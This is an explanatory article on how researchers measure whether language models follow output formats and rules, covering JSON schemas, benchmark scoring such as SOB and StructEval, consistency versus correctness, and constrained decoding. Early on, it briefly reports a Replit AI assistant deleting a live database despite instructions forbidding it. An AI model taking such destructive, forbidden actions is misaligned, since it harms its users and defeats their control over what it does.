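# How researchers measure whether language models follow output formats and stated rules consistently

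## What does it mean for a language model to follow a format or a rule?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People who build products on these models often need answers that are good and also follow a fixed format, such as a record that another program can read, or written rules, such as a word limit or a ban on revealing personal data. Researchers compare models on how often they meet these requirements and whether they do so every time.

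One reason to measure whether models follow formats is that many systems send a model's output straight into a database or another program without a human checking it. A reply in the wrong format can halt the program. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Structured Output Benchmark* that when the format is right but a value is wrong, the error passes into later systems, which have no way to detect it.

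Rules matter because they are one of the main ways to tell a model what it may do, especially when it works as an agent, taking actions such as editing files or buying goods. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### From prompt to response

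A *prompt* is the text given to a model. The model builds its response from *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. One token is then drawn at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and added to the text. This repeats until the response ends. A *run* is one complete generation of a response to a prompt. Two runs of the same prompt can differ because the tokens are sampled again each time.

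*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a prompt asks for bare data, and the response can open with only a curly brace, with probability 0.9, or the word "Sure", with probability 0.1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and one response in ten opens with "Sure". At temperature 0.5 the share falls to about one in eighty, and at temperature 2 it rises to one in four.

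*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. In the example, greedy decoding never produces "Sure", but only because the brace is more probable. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding would start every response with it.

Researchers have often tested models under greedy decoding, but many recent models no longer allow it. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any non-default temperature, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores the setting. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 tells developers to leave temperature out unless they switch off the model's reasoning, the working it generates before its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models that do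 not apply greedy decoding when it is requested. Some services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says only that the service makes a best effort to repeat a response. To find out how much the behaviour of models like these varies, a tester has to run the prompt repeatedly and compare the responses.

### JSON and schemas

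JSON is a way of writing data as plain text, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes it as one of the most widely used formats for exchanging data between applications. A JSON object is a set of named fields inside curly braces. The value of each field can be text in quotation marks, a number, true or false, a list, or another object.

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and nesting that an output must have. Developers commonly write schemas in JSON Schema, a language for validating the structure of JSON data. This schema describes a person with a name and an age:

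```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
    "age": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["name", "age"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

"String" means text and "integer" means a whole number. The last two entries make both fields compulsory and forbid any others.

Valid JSON can still break a schema, for example when an object has a name but lacks a required age. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, while its Structured Outputs feature also ensures that the output fits the developer's schema. Software can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every token that would break the format.

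### One request, four responses

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Ines Duarte, 34, repairs church organs in Porto," the schema above, and an instruction to return only a JSON object with the person's name as text and her age as a whole number. Here are four responses a model might give.

| Response | Does it comply? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": 34}` | Yes | Yes |
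| `{"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": 43}` | Yes | No: the age is wrong |
| `{"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": "34"}` | No: the age is text | Yes |
| `Sure! Here is the data: {"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": 34}` | No: there is text outside the object | Yes |

*Compliance* is whether a response obeys the format or rule it was given, and *correctness* is whether its content is right. The response with the age 43 complies fully, so a program that checks only the schema will accept it. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the response with the original sentence.

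The response with "34" in quotation marks has the opposite problem. Most people would not notice the error, but a program that adds a year to the age may crash or, in some programming languages, append the digit to the text and produce "341". The polite opening breaks the instruction to return *only* JSON, though it looks even more harmless and the object after it is correct. A program that expects the whole response to be JSON will stop at the first letter of "Sure".

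Calling the last two responses correct is partly a convention. Singh and colleagues give no content credit to a response that fails to parse as JSON or violates the schema, so under their scoring the age in quotation marks gets no credit even though it is the right age. This makes sense for someone running a database, who cannot use a record with either kind of error. But a low content score can then come from bad formatting as well as bad reading, and readers have to check the separate compliance score to tell which.

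Real requests usually carry several requirements, and a response can meet one while breaking another. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave contracts to nine language models and to Jev, a system with a built-in multiple-choice interface, and asked each to label statements as supported by the contract, contradicted by it, or neither. Some requests asked for 17 labels in a particular order. In all 180 of its responses to these requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra returned 17 properly formatted labels but sorted them by the statements' identifiers instead of following the requested order. The other language models kept to the requested order whenever they gave a valid response. (The sorting may have happened elsewhere in OpenAI's service rather than in the model; the records are not enough to tell.) Zhang and colleagues accepted Terra's labels as valid and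 recorded the order separately. A stricter scorer could, with equal justification, have failed all 180 responses.

### Consistent, and wrong

*Consistency* is whether a model behaves the same way across repeated runs or equivalent requests, whether or not that behavior is right. If all ten runs of the name-and-age prompt give the age as 43, the model complies every time and is perfectly consistent, but it is never correct. If seven runs return the bare object and three put "Sure!" in front of it, the content is correct and consistent but the format varies. A model can therefore be consistent in one respect but not another, and it can be consistent in breaking a rule, as Terra was in disobeying the order every time.

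Models often make the same error consistently. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 30 statements twelve times each, running each of four arrangements of the request three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all twelve times for 28 statements, and six of those labels were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so for only 25, but just one of those labels was wrong. A buyer who chose on consistency alone would have picked Astra and got more errors that repetition can't reveal. Thirty statements is a small sample, so the ranking of these two models could easily change on a larger one. The gap between consistency and correctness is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears in many other places.

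Greedy decoding can produce the same pattern. In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen-3.5-4B at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its output. Repeating an identical request always produced the same label, but between 20 and 27 percent of the labels were wrong, depending on how the request was arranged.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement among runs on a larger scale, with 50 runs per question at temperature 1. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 often gave consistent answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, but when at least 80 percent of its runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Both models are old by now, but *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 38 models,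 in five waves, on graduate economics problems. On the unaltered problems, when the prompt did not ask for an explanation, answer stability averaged 0.86, where 1 means the same answer every time, and accuracy was 0.55.

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness, since Ding found a weak positive correlation between the two in every comparison, from 0.20 to 0.59. The relationship seems to depend a good deal on task difficulty. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), three of four models were correct more often on easy tasks when they behaved consistently than when they did not. On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in a wrong answer, partly because the study counted a task as hard when the models mostly failed it.

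A measure of consistency is supposed to ignore whether the model succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues use one for agents' results that gives the same score to an agent that fails a task on every attempt and one that always succeeds, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of success.

### Checkers and judge models

When a rule is precise enough, researchers write a *checker*, a program that decides whether each response complies and returns a pass or a fail. For the name-and-age prompt, it would parse the response and compare the result with the schema. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses IFEval, a well-known set of test prompts that covers 25 kinds of rule a program can verify. One of the prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. The checker counts the words and tests whether there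 are at least 400. It takes little compute and returns the same result on the same text every time. It would also pass 400 words of gibberish, because the rule doesn't cover quality.

Many rules can't be checked with a word count or pattern search. These methods can't determine whether an agent took an unauthorised destructive action, for example, because the same command may be fine in one setting and ruinous in another. For such rules, researchers use a *judge model*, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it breaks the rule. Rabanser and colleagues gave a judge model a list of constraints, such as exposing no personal data and performing no destructive operations, and had it identify the violations in each task. Their compliance score is the share of tasks with no violation.

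A judge model can take meaning and context into account, but it has the same weaknesses as the models it judges, so its verdicts also need testing. Ding points out that several judges can agree because they share a bias, so adding more judges helps only to a limited extent.

### The choices behind a comparison

A finding that one model follows instructions better than another depends on which prompts researchers use, what settings they choose, how many runs they make, how they score those runs, and how they combine the results. Changing any one of these choices can change the finding.

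A test with one wording per rule shows how a model handles that wording. Dong and colleagues instead used ten related prompts for each of IFEval's 541 test cases and checked whether a model could pass all ten. Some of the prompts reworded the request, while others changed a detail such as the word count.

Researchers cannot always test every model under the same settings. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, ran its main set of models at temperature zero, except GPT-5.6, which does not support that setting. Any gap between GPT-5.6 and the other models therefore reflects the settings as well as the model. Similarly, Singh and colleagues tried to switch off reasoning in all 21 of their models but could not do so for three.

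The number of runs varies widely between studies. Singh and colleagues scored one response per record, Zhang and colleagues collected 12 per statement, and Ding had 50 per question. A single response can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

The way researchers combine repeated runs can even reverse a ranking. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct label in 81.9 percent of its responses on the 30 repeated statements, compared with 76.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra labelled 22 of the statements correctly all twelve times, while Haiku did so for 19. The average is more useful to someone who can tolerate scattered errors, and the stricter count to someone who needs a correct answer every time the same case is run.

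*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends against merging such figures. It keeps task success, consistency across equivalent inputs and rule compliance as separate measures. It also has testers set the minimum acceptable result for each measure before the first run, when nobody yet knows which model a threshold would favour.

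## How is structured output scored, and is valid output also correct?

Scoring a structured output can involve five checks: whether it parses as JSON, matches the schema, includes all the fields, has the right type for each value, and has the right values. A program can check the parsing, the schema and the types using only the response and the schema. To check the values, it also needs a reference answer, which someone has to write or verify for every test record. That takes a lot of work, and several well-known benchmarks check outputs against the schema but don't check whether the values are right.

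### What an early failure hides

The checks run in sequence, so a response that fails an early one may never reach the rest. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a question-answering pipeline. The prompt stated a schema, and a program validated each response. After a failure, the model received the error message and tried again. Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (about 28 percent) failed. In 681 of those failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a markdown fence, the pair of triple-backtick lines that makes text display as code.

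Developers often strip the code fence from a response, but the remaining output may still be invalid. When Verma stripped the fences from the 681 fenced failures and validated them again, only 48 percent passed. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, which the original parse error had hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of the 681 failures, so the 48 percent mostly reflects that model. For Claude Sonnet 5, 37 of 41 passed.

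Schema check results depend on the schema as well as the model. Verma's schema capped some text fields at 250 or 400 characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often slightly exceeded those caps, which contributed to a failure rate of 15.7 percent. When Verma raised the caps and rechecked the same 178 stored responses, the failure rate fell to 5.6 percent. Another rule required every identifier to start with a letter. A GPT-5.6 model broke that rule by returning `888_7th_avenue`, a faithful identifier for something named after its street address.

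Separate checks of fields and types add little when the schema requires every field and specifies its type. They matter more for lists, because a schema will usually accept two items when the source contains three.

### How the Structured Output Benchmark works

Singh and colleagues built the Structured Output Benchmark, or SOB (April 2026), to score the values in structured output as well as its format. Each record has a passage, a question, a schema and a reference answer. The 5,000 text records use Wikipedia passages and questions that require combining facts from more than one passage. The 209 image records come from PDF documents and the 115 audio records from recorded meetings. Models received these as text too, so that the benchmark would measure extraction rather than image or audio processing. The meeting transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, compared with 900 for the text passages.

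The researchers tested 21 models on text and images and 20 on audio, and collected one greedy response per record. To score a response, their program flattens it into *leaf values*, the individual pieces of text, numbers and so on at the ends of the branches, each with a path that says where it sits. Suppose a passage says that Ines Duarte, 34, repairs church organs in Porto with her apprentices Rui and Marta. This is the reference answer:

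```json
{"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": 34, "city": "Porto",
 "apprentices": ["Rui", "Marta"]}
```

And this is a model's response:

```json
{"name": "Ines Duarte", "age": 34, "city": "Porto, Portugal",
 "apprentices": ["Marta", "Rui"]}
```

Both objects have five leaf values, because each position in the list has its own path. SOB's seven metrics come out as follows.

| Metric | Formula | Score |
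|---|---|---|
| JSON Pass Rate | 1 if the response parses, is an object or list, and fits the schema; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Path Recall | shared paths ÷ reference paths | 5/5 = 1 |
| Structure Coverage | 2 × shared paths ÷ (reference paths + response paths) | 10/10 = 1 |
| Type Safety | response values of the right type ÷ response values | 5/5 = 1 |
| Value Accuracy | reference paths with exactly the right value ÷ reference paths | 2/5 = 0.4 |
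| Faithfulness | average over reference paths of 2 × shared words ÷ (words in reference value + words in response value) | (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.53 |
| Perfect Response | 1 if the whole objects match, ignoring the order of keys; otherwise 0 | 0 |

The response scores perfectly on all four structural metrics, but its Value Accuracy is only 0.4, even though it contains nothing false unless the order of the apprentices matters. Despite its name, Faithfulness measures overlap with the wording of the reference answer, not whether the passage supports the value.

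### Valid output is often wrong

Singh and colleagues treat Value Accuracy as their main metric. The best scores differ greatly between the three sources:

| Source | Best Value Accuracy | Faithfulness of the same model | JSON Pass Rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 88.4% | 85.8% to 99.9% |
| Images | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 83.7% | 74.6% to 99.5% |
| Audio | 23.7% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 46.4% | 53.9% to 99.1% |

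On text, most models nearly always follow the schema, with a median compliance rate of 97.5 percent. But even the open-weight GLM-4.7, which had the most accurate values, got every value in a record right only 52.6 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches are clear errors. For example, one meeting transcript gave the age range of a product's target market as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35" in valid JSON.

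Retrying can repair invalid JSON, but a wrong answer inside a valid schema passes validation and never triggers a retry. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, therefore treats such answers as a separate class of error.

Models also commonly give correct answers in invalid output. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 84.3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems but never produced valid JSON when the prompt gave no guidance on formatting. A score that requires both a correct answer and valid JSON would be zero, and it would reflect the prompt more than the model's arithmetic.

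A model can also copy values correctly but put them in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 48 flat records and asked for the same data in nested JSON. The prompt supplied every value and the rules for where each record belonged, so the models had nothing to look up or infer. On one of the three target structures, Google's Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2 percent of the values but put only 53.4 percent at the right path. This was mostly because it closed a container too early, which put whole groups of records in the wrong part of the tree. The larger Gemma 4 31B got 23 of 24 instances of that structure exactly right, but only 12 of 24 instances of a narrower one.

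SOB's Value Accuracy would treat both a misplaced value and an invented one as a mismatch at the expected path, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reordered the input to match the target and had the models write each record with its full path instead of nesting it. With both changes, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters got every new synthetic instance exactly right.

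The near-perfect compliance on SOB's text records does not necessarily carry over to other tests, either. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a later and longer version of the paper's ranking, Claude Sonnet 5 has a JSON Pass Rate of 98.4 percent. In Verma's study, the same model failed 21.4 percent of attempts, or 9.6 percent excluding attempts whose only error was a code fence. The sample schemas that Singh and colleagues print specify fields, nesting and types. Verma's schemas also restrict the length of text and the characters in identifiers. Apart from the ban on fences, models broke these rules most often.

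### "USA" or "United States"?

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching marks down some correct answers, so not all of the shortfall in Value Accuracy is real error. A model gets no credit for a value if it writes "United States" where the reference has "American", writes "First of December" for "December 1st", or leaves the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number.

Faithfulness is meant to be the more lenient metric, but it gives partial credit for shared words rather than shared meaning. "United States" and "American" share no words, so the score is still zero. The incorrect "25 to 35" shares two words with "15 to 35 years" and scores 0.57. The Faithfulness column therefore doesn't show how many of the mismatches are harmless.

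Some fields may be close to impossible to match. One of the paper's sample schemas is for a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, and it requires a text field called `reasoning`. Two people could both explain the answer well in different words. If many records have fields like this, even a perfect model would score well below 100 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the ranked models, drafted the reference answers for the text records, and a human reviewer accepted or edited them. Exact matching favors a model if the reference answers follow its phrasing, so this may have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the model came only fourth on text. It would be easy to test for this effect by having people write a sample of answers from scratch.

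Reference answers can also be wrong. Singh and colleagues estimate from samples that about 3 percent of the text records contained an error after review, and they corrected the ones they found. Other datasets may contain more errors. Cleanlab's *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* reports many obviously wrong reference answers in public benchmarks, though Cleanlab was introducing its own benchmark at the time.

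A schema can prevent some of these disputes. If it lists the permitted country names, or asks for dates in one numerical format, each answer has only one acceptable form. A model that writes "USA" when the list doesn't include it has broken the format, and the schema check will catch it.

### Does the order of a list matter?

In SOB, the order of a list always affects the score. Singh and colleagues argue that position is part of the answer for receipt lines, speaker turns and timelines, which is reasonable. But in their question about the two directors, the order of the list doesn't matter, and a model that listed them in reverse would still lose four of the six values in the record.

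Omissions can lower the score even more. If a model leaves out the first of ten action items from a meeting, each remaining item moves up one position and no longer lines up with the reference, so the model can score zero on the list even if it found nine of the ten. This may partly explain the low audio scores, since the questions about meetings often ask for such lists.

Other scorers treat order differently. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores the order of keys in an object but counts the order of rows and columns in a table, on the grounds that web services expect data in fixed positions. It scores structure and content separately. For structure, it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and renamings that would turn one tree into the other, divides by the size of the larger tree, and subtracts the result from one. For content, it lists each tree's values with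 their locations and divides the number of entries the two lists share by the number of distinct entries across both. A wrong value counts twice in the denominator, once as a missing entry and once as an extra one. If one value in ten is wrong, the content score is 9/11, or 0.82, whereas SOB's Value Accuracy would be 0.90.

*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) lets whoever writes the schema mark each list as ordered or unordered and choose a comparison for each field, such as exact match or string similarity. For an unordered list, the software finds the pairing of items with the highest total similarity. For an ordered list, it finds the best pairing that keeps the items in sequence, so if one item is missing, the items after it can still be matched correctly.

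The response about Ines Duarte shows how much these settings matter. Object Aligner would give it 0.75 with exact matching, an unordered list and equal weight for the four fields. The score drops to 0.58 if the list is ordered and the scorer penalises both missing and extra items. It rises to 0.94 if the list is unordered and the city field uses Jaro similarity, a standard measure of how many characters two strings share in roughly the same positions. SOB gives the same object 0.4.

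Partial credit can misrepresent how much a difference matters. One of Object Aligner's options for scoring numbers is 1/(1 + the difference), which gives 0.5 to a year that is off by one and 0.99 to a price that is off by a cent. That may be sensible for a price, but a year that is off by one can put a contract in the wrong tax return. String similarity also doesn't account for "USA" and "United States" meaning the same thing. For that, the user has to supply a comparison based on meaning, such as one that uses a language model's internal representations of the text, and Drchal warns that this may make the score less reproducible.

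Drchal compares Object Aligner with three similar tools. Stickler, from Amazon's cloud division, pairs records regardless of order and counts a pair below a similarity threshold as a false detection. ExtractBench uses a language model to align the lists, and STED, built to compare repeated responses, ignores order throughout. Letting the schema decide seems the best of these approaches for people testing their own application, because they know which lists are ordered and which spellings are acceptable. It is less suitable for a public ranking, because two groups could annotate the same schema differently and get different scores from identical responses.

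### When one mistake costs every point

SOB gives no credit for values in a response that breaks the schema. On text records, it also sets Value Accuracy to zero when Structure Coverage, calculated before any penalty, is below 0.95. If the reference answer has ten or fewer values, one missing list item is enough to trigger this rule. Suppose the response about Ines Duarte had the right city but listed only Rui. It would fit the schema, and four of its five values would be right, but its Structure Coverage would be 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4), or 0.89, so its Value Accuracy would be zero. The rule for image and audio records is less strict and would leave this response with 0.78.

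These penalties affect the ranking. Since every response that fails the schema scores zero, dividing a model's Value Accuracy by its JSON Pass Rate gives its accuracy on the responses that passed. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B comes last of the 21 models on text, with a Value Accuracy of 69.3 percent. Its accuracy on the responses that passed is about 81 percent, which would put it thirteenth, just ahead of GPT-5, so its main weakness on this test is formatting.

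The image ranking changes even more. Gemma-4-31B leads with 67.2 percent, almost ten points ahead of GLM-4.7. But Gemma's responses fit the schema 99.5 percent of the time and GLM's only 84.9 percent. Among the responses that passed, both models have an accuracy of about 68 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash reaches 71 percent. Singh and colleagues conclude that schema compliance is not the bottleneck. That is true of the low scores in general, but compliance seems to account for Gemma's lead. (The comparison is imperfect, because a model that fails on the hardest records is then judged on an easier set.)

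On audio, the same adjustment raises the best score only from 24 to 28 percent, so the penalty for breaking the schema explains little of the drop. In a small test with three models, having the provider enforce the schema also made little difference to Value Accuracy.

### How much does the ranking mean?

The overall ranking mostly reflects performance on text, because Singh and colleagues weight the three sources by their number of records, with harder schemas counting for more. This gives text about 93 percent of the weight, images 4 percent and audio 2 percent. If the three sources counted equally, Gemma-4-31B would move from tenth to first on Value Accuracy.

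The overall score also averages all seven metrics, four of which measure structure. In the paper's results, Type Safety adds no information because it equals the JSON Pass Rate for every model. On the Interfaze leaderboard, GPT-5.4 ranks first overall with 87.0 percent and Gemini-3.1-Pro second with 86.9 percent, but Gemini leads on Value Accuracy by 82.0 to 79.8 percent and on perfect responses by 54.2 to 46.9 percent. On these results, Gemini is the better choice for someone who needs correct records.

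Small gaps between scores are not good evidence that one model is better than another. The top three models on text are GLM-4.7 at 83.0 percent, Qwen3.5-35B at 82.8 and GPT-5.4 at 82.5. With 5,000 records, the standard error of each score could be as large as half a point, and errors in the reference answers add to the uncertainty. Chance can affect the audio scores far more because there are only 115 records, and the top four models there are within about two points of each other.

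Singh and colleagues also have a stake in the result. They work for JigsawStack, which wrote the schemas, chose the metrics, and makes Interfaze-Beta, the model ranked fifth on text and sixth overall in their paper. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* says the company wants to measure its own models with the benchmark. The company has released the data and code, so others can check the scores. Since the paper, Interfaze-Beta's Value Accuracy has risen from 79.5 to 80.5 percent under the same name, while the scores of the other models from the paper have stayed the same.

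The leaderboard now covers 29 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Gemini-3.1-Pro has raised the best text score to 84.5 percent, while the best scores on images and audio haven't changed. Gemini had some advantage because its reasoning can't be switched off, while most of the other models ran without reasoning. Verma's October 2026 study includes the newer GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8, which failed 3.5 to 5.3 percent of attempts. The study did not check whether the values in their output were correct.

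Newer models have gained little on SOB. GPT-4.1 has a Value Accuracy of 78.3 percent across all sources, GPT-5.4 has 79.8 and GPT-5.5 has 79.5. Singh and colleagues take the small gains in their own results as a sign that more computing power alone has not solved the problem. Alternatively, models may be approaching the highest score that exact matching allows, given the free-text fields, alternative spellings and errors in the reference answers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read a few hundred mismatches and count the real mistakes. Results with reasoning switched on would also help, since many people use the newest models that way.

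### An older score that became a headline

In March 2026, the University of Waterloo published a news item titled *Structured outputs only 75% accurate*. The figure matches the main result of *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed largely at Waterloo. It covers 18 formats, from JSON and spreadsheets to web pages and diagrams, with 44 types of task and 2,035 examples. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best average score, 75.58 out of 100. The paper calls o1-mini state of the art, but the model dates from 2024 and was well behind the best models by March 2026.

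The headline also wrongly presents the number as the share of outputs that were accurate. For formats such as JSON, Jiang and colleagues give 20 percent of the score for output that parses and 80 percent for the share of expected elements that appear in it. In one task, the model has to invent the details of a scientific article, so no value can be wrong. The scorer checks whether fields such as `title` and `authors[0].name` are present.

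For visual formats, such as web pages, 70 percent of the score comes from a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, which checks the rendered image against a list of questions and answers. People reviewed a sample of 397 of these questions and found that 89 percent could fairly be answered from the image, and that the judge was right on 98 percent of those. The judge therefore seems reliable enough, but checking an image against expected answers is different from checking whether a database record is correct.

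The average also hides large differences between tasks. All the models scored above 95 percent when turning a description into Markdown or a web page, and all scored below 50 percent when writing diagrams in a language called Mermaid, so a developer who only needs JSON learns very little from an average of 75.

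## What changes when software forces the format?

A model that is only prompted to follow a format can still open with "Sure!" instead of a brace. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking tokens that would break the format. OpenAI and Google offer it as a setting, and people who run open models can add it with free tools. It should make every response fit the schema, but some still don't, and the blocking can also change the model's answer.

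### How the software picks each token

The software first turns the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines every string the schema permits. Generation then repeats these steps:

1. A *parser*, a program that tracks how far the text has got through the grammar, works out which tokens could come next.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as *masking*.
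4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It draws a token from what is left and adds it to the text.

The loop stops when the model produces the end-of-text marker, which the parser allows only once the object is complete. If a response could open with either a brace or "Sure", masking removes "Sure" and the brace's probability rises to 1. When the model reaches the age field, the parser rules out a quotation mark, so the model can't write the age as text, but it can still write the wrong number, such as 43 instead of 34.

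Masking requires access to the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's don't give outsiders that access, so people who use closed models depend on whatever format controls the provider has built.

### Valid, but not what the model would have written

The parser checks whether a valid ending exists after each token, but not how likely the model is to write that ending. This can badly distort the results.

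Suppose a model starts its response with 0 (probability 0.9) or 1 (probability 0.1). If it starts with 0, it reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01; if it starts with 1, it always does. Without masking, the probability of a valid response starting with 0 is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and the probability of one starting with 1 is 0.1. Among valid responses, 0 should therefore come first 0.009/0.109 of the time, or about 8 percent. But masking permits both first tokens, because each can lead to a valid ending. The model still starts with 0 in 90 percent of runs, and the mask then forces an ending that the model would almost never have chosen.

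| Method | Valid, starts with 0 | Valid, starts with 1 | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Discard invalid responses and retry | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Token-by-token masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The same thing could happen with a list of permitted countries that includes Honduras and the Netherlands but not Holland. A model that is about to write "Holland" may start with "Ho", and "Honduras" is then the only permitted way to finish.

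*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a faithful method would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left alone, would go on to finish validly. They call this chance *expected future grammaticality*. In the example, it is 0.01 for the token 0 and 1 for the token 1, which gives the 8 percent. Masking in effect replaces this chance with 1 whenever any valid ending exists.

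Park and colleagues also produced the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permitted only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent, because a response that started with 0 had to continue as 00000.

Discarding invalid responses and trying again keeps the valid ones in the right proportions, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit. In the example, it takes about nine on average. Park and colleagues' method records how much probability led to dead ends in earlier responses and adjusts later ones, so it becomes accurate only after many samples. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead fits a small correction model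 once for each grammar, which makes sense when a developer uses the same schema for many requests.

Distortion does not necessarily make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer if that answer fits the format and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because, at each step, masking divides the probability of a permitted token by a number no greater than one. If 1 is the right answer in the example, its probability is 10 percent with or without masking.

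Masking does change the other 90 percent of responses, though. Nearly all of them were invalid without it, so a checker could have caught them, but with masking they are valid and wrong. Compliance rises from 10.9 to 100 percent with no increase in correct answers. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so it doesn't account for the harm to someone who would have accepted "Holland" but gets "Honduras" instead.

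### Which schemas do the tools support?

A tool can enforce a schema only if it supports every feature the schema uses. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, the Washington Post and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. They tested four open tools (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the built-in features from OpenAI and Google's Gemini, generating one response per schema. The table shows the percentage of all schemas for which the output complied. The last column counts only the large schemas that the tool accepted.

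| Tool | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields | Large schemas, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90 | 65 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 9 | 100 |
| Gemini | 86 | 7 | under 1% supported | – |

OpenAI's feature rejected most of the large schemas, but its output complied with every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69 percent of the large schemas but often failed to enforce them. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, it let through invalid data in 38 categories, compared with one for Guidance. The model has to follow any rules that XGrammar doesn't enforce. Outlines mostly exceeded the time limits, which Geng and colleagues set at 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another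 40 to generate the output.

The open tools ran with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Gemini. Guidance did best, but the project that develops it also hosts the benchmark. These results are from January 2025, and the tools may support far more schemas now. It is worth testing a tool on your own schemas before relying on it.

### When enforcement lowers the pass rate

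Turning enforcement on can produce more invalid output, even when the provider supports the schema. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, had models extract data from images into JSON. It compared OpenAI's and Gemini's structured-output interfaces with a prompt that simply included the schema, using about 1,200 examples whose schemas both providers support.

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, interface | Fields matched, prompt only | Fields matched, interface |
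|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.2% | 99.8% | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 94.5% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0% | 95.4% | 71.4% | 68.0% |
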